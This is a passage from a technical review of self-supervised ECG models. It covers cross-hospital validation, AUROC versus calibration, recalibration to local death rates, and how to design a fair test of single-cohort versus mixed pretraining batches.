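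Labels can also differ between hospitals. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues obtained the diagnoses at the outside hospitals by running a language model over the written ECG reports. Some of the ECG model's apparent errors may therefore come from the language model misreading reports, or from differences in how doctors write them. *CardioCLIP* describes a model that predicts raised levels of BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, from ECGs and chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.90 at the hospital that developed it and 0.89 on MIMIC-IV, but the MIMIC-IV test used a related marker, NT-proBNP. The difference of 0.01 therefore reflects both the change of hospital and the change of marker.

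### When outside tests separate the models

In *PACE-ECG*, Cavarra, Lovatelli and colleagues (2026) tested models on cohorts new to both the encoder and the head. They pretrained a small encoder on 800,035 ECGs from MIMIC-IV. Each positive pair was two ECGs recorded from the same patient within 60 days of each other, and the encoder also learned to predict ECG measurements and rhythm abnormalities. They then trained heads on MIMIC-IV labels to predict death and new heart failure after a heart attack. They chose all settings on MIMIC-IV and applied the heads unchanged to patients in Boston and Atlanta from the Harvard-Emory ECG Database.

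The table compares this encoder's AUROCs with those of three others. "Altered copies" has the same design but uses two altered copies of one ECG as the positive pair. The network trained from scratch learned its encoder and head together from the labels.

| Outcome and model | MIMIC-IV | Boston | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death: PACE-ECG | 0.788 | 0.769 | 0.732 |
| Death: DeepECG-SSL | 0.773 | 0.728 | 0.685 |
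| Death: altered copies | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| Death: trained from scratch | 0.747 | 0.650 | 0.659 |
| Heart failure: PACE-ECG | 0.731 | 0.779 | 0.787 |
| Heart failure: DeepECG-SSL | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.709 |
| Heart failure: altered copies | 0.683 | 0.712 | 0.720 |
| Heart failure: trained from scratch | 0.651 | 0.619 | 0.668 |

For predicting death, the altered-copies encoder and the network trained from scratch scored almost the same on MIMIC-IV (0.749 and 0.747), but the altered-copies encoder scored 0.069 higher in Boston. PACE-ECG's lead over DeepECG-SSL was 0.015 on MIMIC-IV and 0.047 in Atlanta. As with the two types of batch, the internal test was a poor predictor of how much the models would differ elsewhere.

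The MIMIC-IV column is a weak test for another reason, because every patient in it also contributed ECGs to pretraining. Atlanta may be a cleaner outside test than Boston, where some patients could have visited both Beth Israel Deaconess and a hospital in the other database.

All of PACE-ECG's pretraining data came from one hospital, so every batch contained a single cohort and the study provides no evidence on mixing cohorts within a batch. It does show that an encoder pretrained on one hospital's recordings can transfer to two others. Khattak and colleagues did not run the equivalent test, which would apply heads trained in Boston on their Boston-only encoder unchanged to other cohorts.

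PACE-ECG predicted heart failure better in Atlanta than on the MIMIC-IV data it was trained on. AUROC depends on the patients as well as the model. If the patients who stay well at one hospital are young and otherwise healthy, they are easy to distinguish from those who develop heart failure. A change in AUROC between hospitals therefore reflects both how well the model transfers and how hard the new patients are to tell apart.

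Training a head on the new hospital's own labels helps to separate the causes of a drop in performance, because it shows how well the encoder could perform there. In Liu's intensive-care study, a model trained on local data beat the transferred one by 0.076, so at least that much of the drop was avoidable.

### Calibration and thresholds

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. A hospital that acts on the predicted risks needs both accurate ranking and good calibration.

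Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups by their risk of dying within five years. Of those who die, 10% are in the low-risk group, 30% in the medium and 60% in the high. Of those who survive, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. These shares are the same at every hospital, so the AUROC is always 0.825. The developer calculates each group's risk in Boston, where 35% of patients die, and a hospital with CODE's death rate of 9% then uses the model.

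| Group | Risk according to the model | Patients per 1,000 at the new hospital | Deaths predicted | Deaths that occur | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 555 | 46 | 9 | 2% |
| Medium | 35% | 300 | 105 | 27 | 9% |
| High | 76% | 145 | 111 | 54 | 37% |

At the new hospital, the model predicts about 260 deaths per 1,000 patients, but 90 occur. Suppose doctors follow up every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, which means the medium and high groups. In Boston, 55% of these patients die within five years. At the new hospital, doctors follow up 445 patients per 1,000, and 18% of them die.

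The hospital can correct the predicted risks if it knows its own death rate. The odds of death are 0.09/0.91 at the hospital and 0.35/0.65 in Boston, so the hospital multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the two, 0.184. For the high group, a predicted risk of 76% means odds of 3.23. The corrected odds are 0.59, which is a risk of 37%. The corrected risk matches the true risk in this group and in the other two.

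With the corrected risks, only the high group is above 20%. Doctors would follow up 145 patients instead of 445, but these include only 54 of the 90 who die, compared with 81 before. The hospital therefore has to choose its threshold again, based on how many patients it can follow up and how serious a missed case is.

The correction works here because the shares in each group are the same at both hospitals. If a new machine had moved patients between groups, the correction would give wrong risks, and the hospital would need outcomes for some of its own patients to detect the error.

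Predictions can also be right on average but too extreme. The calibration slope detects this by comparing predicted log-odds with the outcomes. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 for an overconfident one. If the slope is 0.5 and the predictions are otherwise centred correctly, patients given a risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those given 10% have a true risk of 25%. This error doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

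### Differences in age range

Mean absolute error has a similar weakness, because it depends on how many patients fall in the age range where the model does best. In the ECG study, UK Biobank had the lowest age error of any cohort. Khattak and colleagues found that most UK Biobank participants were between 64 and 66, close to the age at which the model's error was smallest.

Suppose a model's mean absolute error (MAE) at every hospital is 5 years for patients in their sixties and 9 years for everyone else. If 80% of one hospital's cohort and 25% of another's are in their sixties, the MAE is 5.8 years in the first cohort and 8.0 in the second, although the model is equally accurate in both for patients in the same age band. Calculating the error within each age band and weighting the bands equally removes the difference.

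### Settings chosen on the test hospital

A hospital no longer provides an independent test once the developer has used its data to improve the model. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good settings, and each setting's AUROC at the test hospital varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The highest-scoring setting's AUROC will then be about 0.03 too high on average.

Preprocessing also affects how well a model performs on outside cohorts. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues found that their supervised model initially generalised poorly, so they compared the frequency spectra of ECGs from Montreal and UK Biobank. The UK Biobank recordings had more low-frequency movement and a peak at 50 Hz from the British electricity supply. They wrote a program that filters out such differences and rescales every dataset's voltages to Montreal's range, which improved results on other datasets.

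This was sensible engineering, and a hospital could apply the same program to its own recordings. However, UK Biobank had influenced the program's design before serving as an outside test. The hospitals that had no influence on the design provide better evidence of how the model would perform at a new hospital.

### Repeating only the head

Like Khattak's team, Cavarra and colleagues repeated only the training of the head for each pretrained encoder, so their runs do not show how much the result would change with another encoder. AUROC for death in Boston varied from 0.767 to 0.770 across five heads on the PACE-ECG encoder. It varied from 0.628 to 0.690 for the network trained from scratch, where each run also learned a new encoder. Training from scratch on fewer recordings is probably less stable than pretraining, but the narrow range across heads does not rule out large differences between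 pretrained encoders.

In the ECG study, single-cohort batches gave an AUROC 0.010 higher for sex on PTB-XL. The standard error of this difference is 0.0008 when calculated from the variation between heads, but that leaves out the variation between pretraining runs. If the AUROCs of encoders pretrained in the same way from different starting values had a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error with one encoder of each type would be 0.014, and the difference would be almost no evidence that single-cohort batches are better.

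Al-Masud and colleagues measured uncertainty by resampling the test patients 1,000 times. This shows how much a score depends on which patients are in the test set, but not how much it varies between training runs.

### A fair test of batch composition

A fair test would change only the composition of the batches. Every encoder would use the same recordings, preprocessing, batch size and number of training steps. Khattak's single-cohort encoder trained for about 478,000 steps, assuming full batches. Both samplers should also draw from each cohort at the same rate. If the single-cohort sampler draws equally from every cohort, the mixed sampler must do the same, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of giving small hospitals extra weight.

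Batch normalisation would also differ between the two types of batch. The simplest solution is to use group normalisation in all encoders, so that the result reflects only the negatives and the order of the updates.

The best temperature and learning rate may differ between the two types of batch, so the team should search the same number of combinations for each. Scores at the hospital that supplied the labels predict performance at other hospitals poorly, so the team should choose settings using scores from one outside hospital and leave that hospital out of the final comparison.

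The test should also include at least one hospital that is new to both the encoder and the head. Leaving CODE out of the pool would allow a comparison of seen and unseen data on the same patients. The table gives the AUROC for predicting sex in CODE with heads trained in Boston.

| Pretraining pool | Mixed batches | Single-cohort batches |
|---|---|---|
| With CODE | 0.600 | 0.935 |
| Without CODE | Not tested | Not tested |

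The bottom row would show whether batch composition matters for a hospital that contributed nothing to the pool. Comparing the two rows would show whether contributing unlabelled recordings helps or harms a hospital under each method. An encoder pretrained on Boston alone would be a baseline for judging whether pooling is worthwhile.

Each combination needs several encoders trained from different starting values. If the standard deviation between encoders is 0.01, then with five encoders per combination, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of 0.006, and the test could reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.015. The four combinations would take 20 pretraining runs, or about 20 weeks on one graphics card. Two encoders per combination would be enough to confirm a failure as large as the one in Brazil, so a team with less computing power could start with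 two.

The number of labels can also change which encoder looks best. Researchers at Scripps Research pretrained ECG-CLIP on more than 1.7 million ECGs paired with clinicians' notes and published the work in *The Lancet Digital Health* in September 2026. HMP Global Learning Network's *New AI ECG Model Detects Acute MI With Fewer Labeled Examples* (2026) reports that ECG-CLIP beat three other pretrained ECG models when labels were scarce, with as few as ten positive examples of a disease, but that the differences generally disappeared as the number of labels grew. A test of batch composition should therefore train heads on labelled sets of several sizes, from perhaps 100 recordings to 100,000.

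For each hospital, the team should report the AUROC, the average predicted and observed risks, the calibration slope and the score of a locally trained head. Rare outcomes need large cohorts. For example, with 68 deaths in UK Biobank, an AUROC of 0.67 has an uncertainty of about ±0.07, however many survivors the cohort contains.

An average over all the hospitals is not enough, because very large gains at two of them can hide the lack of any gain at the others. The number of unseen hospitals also limits the conclusion, however many patients each one has. If the two types of batch were equally good, one or the other would still do better at every hospital half the time in a test on two hospitals, and about 3% of the time in a test on six.
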